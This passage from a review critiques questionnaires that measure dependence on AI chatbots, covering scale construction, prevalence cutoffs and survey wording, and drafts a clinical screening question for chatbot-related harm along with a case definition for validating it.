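| **AI Chatbot Dependence Scale** | 8 | Earlier technology scales, interviews | 200 Paraguayan students (Spanish version) | One | None described | None | None described |
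| **Conversational AI Dependence Scale** | 20 | Earlier technology scales, 31 interviews | 547 and 687 Chinese students | Four | None described | None described | None described |
| **LLM-D12** | 12 | Its developers' own theory | 526 people in the UK | Two | None described | None described | None described |
| **PUCAI-6** | 6 | A social media addiction scale | Chinese adults | One total score | None described | None described | None described |
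| **Emotional dependence scale** | 5 | Not described | 5,855 people, including school pupils | One | None described | None described | None described |
| **Dependence on AI Scale** | 5 | DSM-5 criteria | 528 university students | One | None described | None described | None described |
| **AI Dependence Scale** | 5 | Smartphone addiction scales | 3,843 Chinese adolescents | One average score | None described | Average above 2 out of 4 | None described |

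Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) tested the Spanish version of the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale and report that the scale has no clinical cutoff (*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*). Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) tested the Spanish version of LLM-D12 on 386 people and report that its questions form the same two groups in English, Arabic and Spanish (*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*).

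Judging by its name, the Clinical AI Dependency Assessment Scale may have been made for patients. He and colleagues briefly say it proposes a broader clinical profile, and they warn that several of the new scales still need independent validation.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about basic facts. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale derives from smartphone questionnaires according to He and colleagues, but from the gaming criteria according to other researchers. Vasiliu gives its range as 11 to 55 points, but the scale has 11 questions scored from one to four, so the maximum is 44.

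### What the questions ask

The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale measures how much people rely on chatbots and like having them around. People rate how much they agree that they would feel anxious or uncomfortable without chatbots, need to open one before starting work, and would struggle to find information without one. Five other statements are about asking for help even with easy tasks, preferring chatbots to other people or activities, keeping them open in the background, spending more and more time on them, and finding life without them uncomfortable.

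None of the eight items is about lost sleep, failed exams or attempts to cut down. The one about preferring chatbots to other people or activities comes closest to describing harm. Someone could agree with most of the others without being harmed. Barrios and colleagues want to distinguish dependence from ordinary help with studying, but a student who keeps a chatbot open while revising still scores points.

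LLM-D12 has six statements about practical reliance, such as using a chatbot as the "go-to" for decisions, and six about treating it as a companion. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *LLM-D12* that dependency "does not necessarily indicate dysfunction". That is sensible, but it means a high score can't identify harmful use without further questions.

Tran and colleagues point out that people who use a chatbot to work faster and people who use it to cope with loneliness can get similar totals on the older scales. LLM-D12 should at least separate these two groups, but its two factors correlate at about 0.7, so the scores overlap a good deal.

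Some scales ask about harm, but only in a minority of their questions. In PUCAI-6, one of the six questions is about conflict or impairment. In the Conversational AI Dependence Scale, six of the 20 are about damage to relationships, other activities and the ability to cope. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines dependence as involving significant impairment, yet a student can get a high score without reporting any. Answers run from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). A student who answered 5 to the other 14 questions and 1 to all six about harm would average 3.8, the same as the average student in the paper's second sample.

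The five-question Dependence on AI Scale is odder because much of it sounds like worry about being left behind by AI. Its components are feeling vulnerable, worrying about relevance and performance, needing to maintain an up-to-date image, seeking validation from others, and fearing obsolescence. A translator who has never used a chatbot but expects one to take her job might identify with these feelings.

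### What factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha show

The developers of these scales rely mostly on two kinds of statistical evidence. One is factor analysis, which researchers also used to group the questions in the internet scales. It gives each question a loading, which shows how closely answers to that question follow answers to its group of questions as a whole. In Barrios and colleagues' study, the statement that life without chatbots would be uncomfortable had the highest loading (0.87), and the one about keeping them open in the background had the lowest (0.54).

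Yankouskaya and colleagues reduced 26 statements to 12 using factor analysis and other checks. They then tested the 12 on participants whose answers they had set aside, which guards against chance patterns. But this procedure selects statements whose answers correlate, which aren't necessarily the ones that matter to a clinician.

They dropped one statement that, judging by its label, seems to have been about having less time for the rest of life. Its loading was only 0.37. They also dropped one about spending no more time on the chatbot than needed, because answers to it didn't rise steadily with the rest of the scale. Both decisions make statistical sense, since people who are short of time are not always the ones who find a chatbot comforting. But these may have been two of the more useful statements for a screener.

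Cronbach's alpha summarizes how consistently people answer a scale's questions, usually as a number from zero to one. For *k* questions whose answers correlate at *r* on average, it is roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Eight questions with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 0.84, which is close to the 0.83 that Barrios and colleagues found. Twenty questions with the same average correlation have an alpha of 0.93, so a longer scale looks more consistent even if its questions are no better.

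Asking nearly the same thing twice also raises alpha. LLM-D12 includes "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone" and "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others". These two items have the highest loadings on the scale, both above 0.9. People who agree with one will usually agree with the other, whether the chatbot is helping them through a bad month or replacing their friends.

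Alpha also comes from a single sitting, so it doesn't show whether people would give the same answers a few weeks later. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale did have a retest, which found good agreement. Chen and colleagues compared one half of their questions with the other half, which also measures consistency within a single sitting. A paper by He and colleagues credits the newer scales with good stability over time and cites Chen and colleagues, whose paper contains no retest.

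Neither factor analysis nor alpha uses any information about whether people are worse off. A scale could do well on both if all its questions measured enthusiasm, much as the satirical friends questionnaire did.

Comparisons with questionnaires about mental health and daily life have given mixed results. In a study of 200 students in Paraguay, dependence scores had almost no correlation with symptoms of anxiety (0.07) or depression (0.10). Students who screened positive for anxiety scored about three points higher on the dependence scale, which runs from eight to 56, but the association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex, type of university and field of study. A sample of this size could have missed a modest link. Only 5% of the students used chatbots mainly for emotional support, so the study also provides little evidence about people who do.

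Chen and colleagues found much stronger associations among 892 Chinese students. The total score correlated at 0.43 with depression and at 0.74 with difficulties with friends. The questions about harm had the strongest associations, at 0.54 with depression and 0.78 with difficulties with friends, while the questions about using a chatbot to improve one's mood correlated with depression at only 0.27. This suggests that a screener would work better if it kept the harm questions and dropped most of the rest.

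Students with high scores reported far more trouble with friends and family, but the total score had almost no correlation with wellbeing (−0.05), even though the wellbeing measure included satisfaction with relationships. A weak negative association appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how much the students used chatbots and for their age, year and gender.

One possible explanation is that some students tend to agree with whatever statement they read. The dependence scale and the questions about friends both asked for agreement, while the wellbeing questions asked about satisfaction. Both questionnaires also cover damage to relationships, so part of the 0.78 may come from asking about the same thing twice.

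The original paper attached the wrong factor names to its list of questions, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correction*. Anyone who followed that version would have scored the six questions about harm as questions about loss of control, so researchers who want only the harm questions have to be careful which ones they take.

### Studies that define one thing and measure another

The same confusion appears in the wider research. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use found by searching two databases in July 2025. More than half of the studies sampled university students, and 17 came from China. The reviewers noted how each study defined the problem, then read its questions, when available, to see what it had actually measured.

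They sorted both definitions and questions into addiction or compulsive use, cognitive over-reliance, and emotional dependence. The two often didn't match.

| How the study defined the problem | Studies compared | Measured it that way | Measured something else or a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Addiction or compulsive use** | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| **Cognitive over-reliance** | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| **Emotional dependence** | 6 | 1 | 5 |

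A few studies count in more than one row, and one of the seven in the top row also measured emotional dependence. The sorting also depends on the reviewers' judgment. Still, four of the six studies of emotional dependence measured it with questions designed for addiction. A finding from one of these studies that lonely people are "emotionally dependent" on chatbots might mean that lonely people find it hard to stop using them.

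Dagnino and colleagues examine in detail a study that treated dependence on ChatGPT mainly as a pattern of behaviour among people using it to learn. Some of its statements fit that definition, such as "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT". Others, such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", concern attachment. It also included "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", which a satisfied user with no problem could agree with.

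A student who can't stop using the chatbot, one who has grown fond of it and one who prefers it to a search engine could therefore get similar scores. The study also looked at satisfaction with ChatGPT. Someone who always prefers ChatGPT for finding information is probably satisfied with it, so the scale's wording alone would produce some association between satisfaction and "dependence".

The names of a scale's parts can also be misleading. An 18-question scale for dependence on language models has a part called "functional dependence". In addiction research that phrase means dependence that impairs a person's functioning, but this part mostly measures trust in the chatbot's answers. The questions about symptoms and impairment are in the other part, "existential dependence", so a clinician who read only the names would probably look at the wrong score.

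Researchers also reuse scales for purposes their developers didn't intend. Five other studies in the review used the Dependence on AI Scale, which includes questions about obsolescence and image. One of them combined questions about dependence with questions about AI anxiety, then studied AI anxiety as a separate influence on dependence. Because the questions overlapped, the two were likely to be related.

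### Assuming that it is an addiction

Borrowing symptoms from addiction research creates a circular argument, because researchers can hardly find symptoms they don't ask about. They take the symptoms of gaming disorder or smartphone addiction, such as craving, tolerance and withdrawal, and put "ChatGPT" in place of the game or the phone. When some people agree with the resulting statements, the researchers conclude that these people are addicted to ChatGPT and that the symptoms of this addiction are craving, tolerance and withdrawal.

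Vasiliu calls this a risk of "conceptual tautology", and adds that the scales may simply describe broader internet problems in a new setting. Dagnino and colleagues similarly argue that most scales "presuppose rather than test" that problematic AI use resembles gambling, gaming or social media use. One study of users of the companion app Replika even took seven of its questions from a scale for fast-food addiction.

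Chen and colleagues interviewed 31 students before writing their scale. Interviews can reveal problems that no questionnaire anticipated, but the researchers based their questions on addiction theory and earlier scales, and chose students who had rated their own dependence above 7.88 out of nine. It isn't surprising that these students described tolerance, withdrawal and relapse. They also mentioned virtual intimacy and handing over their thinking to chatbots, but the final scale has no separate score for either.

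The later validity checks can be circular too. Chen and colleagues used the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale as one source for their questions, then counted a correlation of 0.51 with the same scale as evidence of validity. Yankouskaya and colleagues avoided the addiction criteria when they wrote LLM-D12, but they compared it with a short version of the Internet Addiction Test. A correlation with an older scale is reassuring only if the older scale identifies people in trouble, and the evidence for that is weak.

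The addiction criteria have some value, and Dagnino and colleagues accept that several studies found signs of tolerance, withdrawal and compulsive use. But they object to relying on these criteria alone, which can miss harms such as coming to prefer a chatbot to other people. A better approach would be to start with people whose lives have clearly suffered and identify which questions distinguish them from heavy users who are doing well.

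### How 24% of adolescents came to be dependent on AI

Researchers produce prevalence figures by setting a cutoff on a scale like this. In *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. They classified 17.14% as dependent on AI in the first survey and 24.19% in the second.

The adolescents rated five statements from one (strongly disagree) to four (strongly agree), and those who averaged above two counted as dependent. Two presumably meant "disagree", so a pupil who disagreed with four statements and agreed with one would average 2.2 and count as dependent. Huang and colleagues give no clinical reason for this cutoff.

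The answers to the individual statements give a more modest picture.

| What pupils reported | Spring 2022 | Autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Feeling dependent on AI** | 9.56% | 17.27% |
| **Excessive use** | 12.32% | 19.74% |
| **Harm to studies or relationships** | 9.35% | 14.08% |
| **Withdrawal symptoms** | 9.68% | 15.51% |
| **Loss of control** | 15.73% | 19.91% |
| **Counted as dependent** | 17.14% | 24.19% |

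More pupils counted as dependent than reported any single symptom. In both surveys, far fewer pupils reported harm to their studies or relationships than counted as dependent, so more than two in five of the "dependent" pupils can't have reported such harm. The harm figures are still high enough to deserve attention, but they too come from pupils' responses to a single statement they read in class.

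The survey may also have little to do with chatbots. Huang and colleagues defined AI broadly, and their examples included Siri, other voice assistants and service robots. The definition in their paper also lists ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, months after the spring survey. Either the definition changed between the two surveys, which could explain some of the rise, or a date in the paper is wrong. Vasiliu nevertheless cites the 17% and 24% as figures for addictive use of generative chatbots.

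The two surveys made it possible to test whether dependence comes before distress, which most studies in this field can't do. Pupils with more symptoms of depression or anxiety in spring tended to score higher on AI dependence in autumn, but dependence in spring did not predict depression or anxiety in autumn. On average, dependence scores rose between the surveys while depression and anxiety fell slightly.

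Huang and colleagues concluded that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present. That was reasonable for voice assistants in 2022, for those two outcomes over a period of half a year. The result doesn't show whether a teenager who talks to a companion app every night in 2026 will lose sleep or friends, but it is evidence against treating a high score on this scale as a sign that AI is making someone ill.

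Other prevalence claims have similar problems. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 students in Zimbabwe in which 32.7% showed addictive patterns and 65.8% reported failed attempts to reduce their use. If the second figure covers all the students, about twice as many reported failed attempts as showed addictive patterns. In that case, a screener built around failed attempts might flag most of a class.

Chen et al. describe dependence among Chinese students as relatively high, though their scale has no threshold for "high". In support, they note that more than half of the students used chatbots for over two hours a day. The students used them mostly to look things up, write, translate and study, so the two hours may often have been homework. He et al. warn against treating figures like these as the prevalence of a disorder.

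### No comparison with a clinical interview

None of these studies compared a scale with a clinician's judgment. Chen et al., Barrios et al., Yankouskaya et al. and Huang et al. compared their scales with other questionnaires. For the remaining scales, the three reviews mention no comparison with a clinical interview. Such a comparison may exist elsewhere, particularly for the Clinical AI Dependency Assessment Scale, but Vasiliu describes the current evidence as "without clinical correlates".

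Without that comparison, nobody can work out a scale's sensitivity or specificity. Some researchers recommend the scales for screening anyway. In the conference poster *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026) say their results support using the five-question scale for "screening and research". Their sample of 5,855 is large, and they found that the questions work similarly for both sexes and across school stages. But even a large sample can't show whether high scorers are worse off unless someone examines them.

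He and colleagues likewise call the Dependence on AI Scale an efficient screening tool, but they say that all these instruments are for research, not clinical diagnosis. The scale is efficient in that it has only five questions. It is unknown how many patients with a real problem it would find, or how many patients without one it would flag.

Vasiliu describes a case that shows what an interview can add. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on an idol he admired, and spent about two hours a day with them. He would probably have scored high on the companion half of LLM-D12, but so would a man who enjoys the same role-play and sleeps well. His psychiatrist learned that he was ruminating and under considerable stress, and that his sleep and work had suffered.

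## How should the question be worded?

The psychiatrist treating the man with five virtual lovers learned about his lost sleep and trouble at work by talking to him. A screener has to uncover facts like these with one or two fixed sentences, which patients will read quickly and won't always interpret the same way. Survey researchers know a lot about how people answer such questions, but little of their evidence is about chatbot use.

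### What counts as a chatbot?

"AI" is too broad a term for a screener. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology "AI" first brought to mind, and only about three in ten mentioned chatbots. Others mentioned robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%) or search engines (3%). The Knowledge Media Research Center's survey series *Evolution of AI perceptions* also includes Siri and Alexa in its definition of AI, so someone who only sets timers by voice would count as a user.

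Naming a few products makes the question clearer. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asks whether people ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and asks separately about the AI summaries above search results. A screener should leave those summaries out, since reading one isn't having a conversation and people often see them without choosing to.

The choice of examples also matters, because a teenager who talks only to a character in a role-play app may not see it as similar to Copilot. The survey in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) covered Character.AI and Meta AI as well as ChatGPT and Gemini. Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* lists 11 services and leaves space for others, but a list that long is impractical for a screener and would soon be out of date.

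A short description of a chatbot, with two or three examples, is probably enough. It won't settle every case, such as whether an assistant that drafts emails inside a word processor counts. But if the question is about harm, a doubtful case matters only when the patient thinks the assistant has harmed them, and the clinician would want to know about that anyway.

### What period should it cover?

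Surveys of AI use cover anything from a week to a lifetime. Epoch AI asks about the past seven days, West Health (2026) about the past 30 days, KFF about the past year, and Pew about "ever". *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind RAND's figures, reports that only 42.8% of young people who had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice did so at least monthly. A question about the past month would therefore identify fewer than half as many users as one about "ever".

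A week is probably too short a period to ask about harm, because chatbot use could make someone miss an important exam one week and cause no trouble the next. Over a year, people forget things, and a problem may be over by the time a clinician hears of it. Three months seems a reasonable compromise, but it is a guess that researchers would have to test against other periods. If a clinic asked only once a year, a three-month question would miss problems that began and ended in the other nine months.

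### Behaviour, feelings or consequences?

A question can ask what patients do with a chatbot, how they feel about it or what has happened to them as a result. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) found large differences between the answers. In the summer of 2025 they surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Participants described in writing what AI dependence meant to them, said whether they felt dependent, and rated statements from existing scales.

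Seventy-four participants agreed that they were dependent, but most of them did not report the problems the scales measure. Their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for everyone else. Both groups had a median of 1, the lowest possible answer, for statements about lost sleep, damaged relationships and failed attempts to cut down.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales don't match young people's experience. They have a point, because participants often wrote about losing skills and confidence, which many scales barely cover. One noticed their coding skills "begin to atrophy", and another said they had learned less because they had AI do their schoolwork.

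But many participants may have felt dependent without being harmed. To keep the wording neutral, the researchers mentioned that people can also be "dependent" on glasses. A participant who read this before rating their own dependence could reasonably say that they depended on ChatGPT without harm. A screener for harm should therefore ask about consequences and avoid the word "dependent".

Questions about purpose are also harder to answer than they look. McBain's team analysed 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, according to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026). The share concerning mental health was 0.21% when they counted only real people seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% when they counted any mental health content. A patient asked about using AI "for your mental health" would similarly have to decide what counts, for example whether complaining about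 a boss does. The survey of young people avoided some of this difficulty by asking about advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed".

### Why hours of use make a weak question

People are poor at estimating their use of technology, so answers to "How many hours a day do you use chatbots?" can be inaccurate, even though the question looks more objective than one about feelings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 66 comparisons between self-reported digital media use and use logged by devices or accounts. The correlation was 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use.

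The average self-report came within 5% of the logged average in three of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in the other 23, so a clinic couldn't correct the answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Parry and colleagues explain that people find it hard to remember things they do often, briefly and alongside other activities. One of the researchers adds in Flux that people in psychological distress seem to be even worse at estimating. Psychiatric patients' answers to a screening question may therefore be even less accurate.

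Nearly all of these comparisons were about phones or social media, and none were about chatbots. A long conversation with a chatbot may be easier to remember than 50 glances at a phone. Asking people to count their messages, as Epoch AI does, might not help, because Parry and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between estimates of time and volume.

They also found that scales of problematic use correlated with logged use at only 0.25, which is another reason not to treat hours as a substitute for harm. The low correlation isn't necessarily a fault in the scales, since a good measure of harm doesn't have to track hours closely.

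*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from a parental monitoring app on the devices of 6,488 children aged 4 to 17. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 2,072 of them used a generative AI app.

| Daily use among the 2,072 users | Minutes |
|---|---|
| **Median** | 0.18 |
| **Mean** | 2.37 |
| **Heaviest user** | 172.5 |

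The median measured AI use is about 11 seconds a day. This certainly underestimates total use, because the data leave out browsers and voice conversations, and for most apps the researchers measured only typing. AI use has probably also grown since then. Still, if use is roughly this uneven, most young people would choose the lowest answer to a question about hours, and the few who chose the highest wouldn't necessarily be the ones experiencing harm.

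In Milton and colleagues' study, participants who felt dependent did not differ from the others in the length of a typical session. They did use chatbots more often, with a median of "several times a day" compared with "several times a week". But plenty of people use a chatbot several times a day at work, so frequency isn't a good sign of harm either.

### Yes or no, or how many times?

A yes-or-no question is quick, but patients have to decide whether one bad evening is enough for a yes. Words such as "sometimes" and "often" have a similar problem, because people interpret them differently. Agree-or-disagree statements are probably the worst choice, since some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

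When a harm consists of separate events, clinicians can ask how many times it happened, as they do in the single alcohol question. *Comparison of Methods for Alcohol and Drug Screening in Primary Care Clinics* (McNeely, Adam and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar question about how many times a patient has used drugs in the past year. Patients will probably remember how many times they missed work much better than how many times they opened an app, because missing work is rarer and has consequences. A number also lets researchers choose the cutoff later, from data, whereas asking whether something happens "too often" leaves the cutoff to each patient.

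### Who should ask, and what might patients hide?

Some patients will hide their chatbot use however well a clinic words the question. In a survey for the appointment-booking company Zocdoc, more than one in five patients said they had hidden AI use from a doctor, and nearly a quarter said they hadn't but would (Zocdoc's *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*). The most common reason, given by 39%, was fear that the doctor would judge them. The survey covered 1,186 patients, according to HealthExec. It was market research by a company with an interest in AI, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

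Patients may be more embarrassed by what they discuss with a chatbot than by the fact that they use one. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam found that 18% of US adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. That is more than half of the 34% who use them for any health reason in the survey.

According to a National Academies presentation, a question can be sensitive because it is intrusive, because the answer could get someone into trouble, or because one answer looks bad. A question about chatbots could be sensitive in all three ways for a student who has cheated on an essay or a man who has a virtual girlfriend.

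*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), a review, reports that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite its finding that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their drug use. Chatbot use is legal and much more common than drug use, so patients will probably hide it less often, but nobody knows how much less.

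People tend to be more open on a form or a screen than with an interviewer. *Asking Sensitive Questions* (1996) compared a face-to-face interview with two methods in which people answered alone on a computer. The method changed how much sensitive behaviour people reported, and answering alone narrowed the gap between men's and women's answers. A gap in reported sexual partners suggests misreporting, because men's and women's totals should be similar.

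McNeely and colleagues found something similar in six primary care clinics with 93,114 patients. Clinics where patients completed the screening themselves, usually on a tablet or kiosk, detected more risky drinking than the one clinic where staff asked the questions. But the comparison was not randomized, and that clinic's patients differed from the others in income and ethnic background. Patients elsewhere seem to accept tablets. In *Implementation of substance use screening in rural federally-qualified health center clinics*, patients completed 92.9% of the screening themselves, although they could have had a medical assistant ask the questions.

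Overall, it is better to start by having patients answer a written question themselves before the appointment, then have the clinician follow up. Some patients will need help, including those who read poorly or are too unwell to concentrate. A clinic should test the spoken version separately, because staff may soften the wording.

*Tipsheet Sensitive Questions* (2020), from the Duke Initiative on Survey Methodology, advises reassuring people about privacy and placing sensitive questions neither too early nor too late. In a clinic, the reassurance has to be true. If the answer goes into the medical record, or if staff must act on a risk of suicide, the form shouldn't promise that nobody else will know.

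A neutral introduction might also help. Michigan Public reported that Saba suggests therapists begin by mentioning that many people use these tools. A written screener could say, "Many people use AI chatbots. The next question is about whether this has affected your daily life." This mentions neither benefits nor dangers, so it shouldn't push patients towards either answer. There seems to be no experiment showing that such an introduction makes people more honest about chatbots. A clinic should also ask about harm before asking about amount of use, in case the order effect found with CAGE occurs here too.

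### Versions for adolescents and parents

Most young people who ask a chatbot for mental health advice tell nobody, so a parent's "no" to "Does your child use a chatbot for emotional support?" may only mean that the child hasn't mentioned it.

A parent version should ask about things parents can see, such as whether their child has stopped seeing friends or is up at three in the morning typing, and leave the judgment to the clinician. Some of Milton and colleagues' participants described other people they considered dependent. They had noticed friends who always had ChatGPT open or who paused in conversation to look up answers, but they also made harsher judgments, such as that someone was making "no effort to learn, grow, or think independently". Parents would probably mix observations with judgments in the same way.

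Adolescents need examples from their own lives, such as missing school or football practice instead of work, and they need to answer where a parent can't see the screen. For younger children, a parent version may be the only practical choice. In Maheux and colleagues' data, 9.4% of children aged 8 to 9 had used a generative AI app, and many children that age would struggle to connect a missed activity with chatbot use. A parent's answers will often differ from the child's, and a clinic shouldn't assume that the parent is right.

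### Cognitive interviews

Before testing a question on hundreds of patients, researchers can use cognitive interviews to find out how a few people understand it. Each participant answers the question while thinking aloud, and the interviewer then asks follow-up questions such as "What did you include as a chatbot?" or "How did you arrive at three times?" The researchers revise the wording and try it on new participants until they find no more serious misunderstandings.

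A student might answer "no" to a question about relying on AI, then explain in an interview, "I only use it for homework." Her answer looks fine on the form, but it leaves out the use that worries her teachers. Another participant might answer "yes" because he thought of the navigation app in his car. Neither mistake would necessarily lower Cronbach's alpha.

Milton and colleagues' survey can help prepare for such interviews because it shows what young adults mean by dependence. Participants described turning to a chatbot first for almost everything, using it to save time, and handing over learning, decisions or managing their feelings. Someone who takes dependence to mean saving time will answer a question about it very differently from someone who takes it to mean being unable to cope alone. But the participants typed short answers online, so nobody could ask them what they meant.

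Interviews should include both people harmed by a chatbot and heavy users who are doing well, because a question may be clear to one group and confusing to the other. A dozen interviews can reveal a misunderstanding, but they can't show how common it is or how many true cases the question would find.

### From a poor question to a draft

"Do you rely on AI too much?" sounds like a natural screening question, but almost every part of it is a problem:

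- "AI" could mean a chatbot, Siri or a search summary.
- "Rely" covers a blind man who uses ChatGPT to read his post as well as a student who can no longer write an essay.
- "Too much" leaves patients to judge themselves by a standard that nobody has given them.
- There is no time period, so a problem from 2024 could count.
- The question sounds like an accusation, and "no" is an easy way to avoid being judged.
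- A yes doesn't tell the clinician what has gone wrong.

Three revisions remove most of these faults.

| Step | Wording | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Name the product and the period** | In the past three months, have you relied too much on an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI? | "Relied too much" is still a vague judgment. |
| **2. Ask about consequences** | In the past three months, has using an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI, caused problems with your sleep, work, studies or relationships? | "Problems" is vague, and a yes could refer to any of four areas. |
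| **3. Ask about one kind of event** | In the past three months, how many times have you missed work, a class, an appointment or plans with other people because you were using an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI? | Patients still have to decide whether the chatbot was the reason. |

The last version is a draft for testing and is not yet ready for clinics to use as a screener. It covers only neglect of people and duties, one of the harms a general clinic might ask about. It would miss a woman who sleeps three hours a night because of a chatbot but always goes to work.

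The draft might also miss people who have already given up most of their commitments. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous describes a man with OCD and anxiety who has stopped going to his weekly support groups and spends several hours each night with a chatbot. He says it "understands me better than anyone", so he would probably answer no to the original question. He might also answer "none" to the draft, because he chose to leave the groups and doesn't count their meetings as missed. If interviews showed that patients read the question this way, researchers could change "missed" to "missed or stopped going to".

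The draft could also produce false alarms. A programmer who missed dinner with friends because she was using an AI coding assistant to fix a bug could truthfully answer "once", even though the cause was a deadline. Adding "apart from use for work or study" would exclude her, but it would also exclude a student who misses classes because he spends all night perfecting essays with ChatGPT. Researchers would have to test both versions.

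## What counts as a true case, and who must be in the validation study?

To test either version of the draft question, researchers need a separate way to decide which patients a chatbot has harmed. Without an agreed diagnosis, they would have to define harm themselves, and every accuracy figure would depend on their definition.

The choice of reference standard can affect how accurate a screener appears, even for conditions with an agreed diagnosis. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression screener. The usual cutoff had a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% in studies that used semi-structured interviews, in which a trained clinician asks follow-up questions and uses judgment. Across cutoffs, sensitivity was typically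 21 percentage points lower in studies that used fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can read out word for word.

Leaving the definition of a true case vague doesn't solve the problem. *Presence of problematic and disordered gambling in older age* reports that critics fault the South Oaks Gambling Screen, an older questionnaire, for having no clear definition of problem gambling and too many questions about borrowing money.

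### A provisional case definition

Vasiliu suggests four features that could identify problematic chatbot use: loss of control, shown by failed attempts to cut down; impairment at work, in study or in social life; emotional reliance, meaning use to manage mood or cope with distress; and continued use despite knowing about the harm. He calls the framework tentative and doesn't say how many features a patient needs. Applying it to four people from earlier sections, two of them imaginary, shows its strengths and weaknesses.

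| Person | Loss of control | Impairment | Emotional reliance | Continues despite known harm | Is the chatbot doing harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient in the AWARE sample note, who copes better with anxiety** | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Man with five virtual lovers** | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| **Woman who thought her husband was writing the replies** | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No, she saw no problem | Probably |
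| **Man who stopped his medication because of a chatbot** | No | Not yet | No | No | Yes, he is in danger |

Requiring all four features would probably exclude everyone in the table. The man with the virtual lovers agreed with his psychiatrist to replace them with two characters resembling caring sisters, and he improved over the next ten days. His ability to do that suggests he probably still had a good deal of control. Requiring awareness of harm excludes the patients with the least insight, who may need help most.

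Requiring any two features would instead count too many people as cases. A widower who talks to a chatbot about his grief every night, and has twice failed to cut down, would count as a case even if he sleeps well and sees his friends.

Emotional reliance shouldn't count towards a case, because it is often harmless. Impairment is the most useful of the four, but it needs to include serious danger, or the definition would miss a man who has stopped his medication but not yet relapsed. A workable definition might be that the patient's health, safety, relationships, work or study has suffered significantly or been in serious danger in the past three months, and that chatbot use has probably contributed. Interviewers would record loss of control separately, so that any screening question about failed attempts to cut down can be compared with that record.

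"Probably contributed" is the hardest part to judge. An interviewer could ask whether the chatbot use or the trouble came first, whether things improved when the patient used the chatbot less, and whether an illness or a deadline would explain the trouble equally well. Some cases will remain doubtful, so researchers could let interviewers answer "possibly" and report the screener's accuracy twice, counting those patients first as cases and then as non-cases.

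Interviewers also need a rule about distress when a chatbot is unavailable. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users described grief and anger, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support. Being upset for a week after such a loss isn't enough to make someone a case.

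### Who should decide?

The best main reference standard is probably a semi-structured interview about impairment and control, conducted by a clinician who doesn't know the patient's screener answers. Stinchfield, Wynne and colleagues (2017) similarly compared three gambling questions with a clinician's diagnostic interview in 105 Canadian adolescents, in *Development and Psychometric Evaluation of the Brief Adolescent Gambling Screen (BAGS)*. But they chose the three questions from a longer scale using the same adolescents' data, so the screener needs testing on new people. They also had DSM criteria for gambling. There are none for harmful chatbot use, so researchers would first have to show that two clinicians who hear the same interview usually reach the same decision.

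Interviewers need to be blind to patients' screening answers, because they may expect to find a problem if they know that a positive answer led to the invitation. *Clinical reappraisal of the composite international diagnostic interview version 3.3*, from Qatar, describes one way to limit this bias. The researchers included extra people who had answered yes to the opening questions about a disorder but did not meet its full criteria, so that interviewers couldn't assume that a yes meant a diagnosis.

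An interview also shares a weakness with the screener, because both rely on what the patient notices and is willing to say. If a patient hides the same thing twice, the two will agree and both be wrong. Other sources could catch some of these errors:

- **An expert panel** could review the interview, medical records and several months of follow-up, as psychiatrists sometimes do for difficult diagnoses. This is expensive, and panel members who all think companion apps are unhealthy may agree with one another and still be mistaken.
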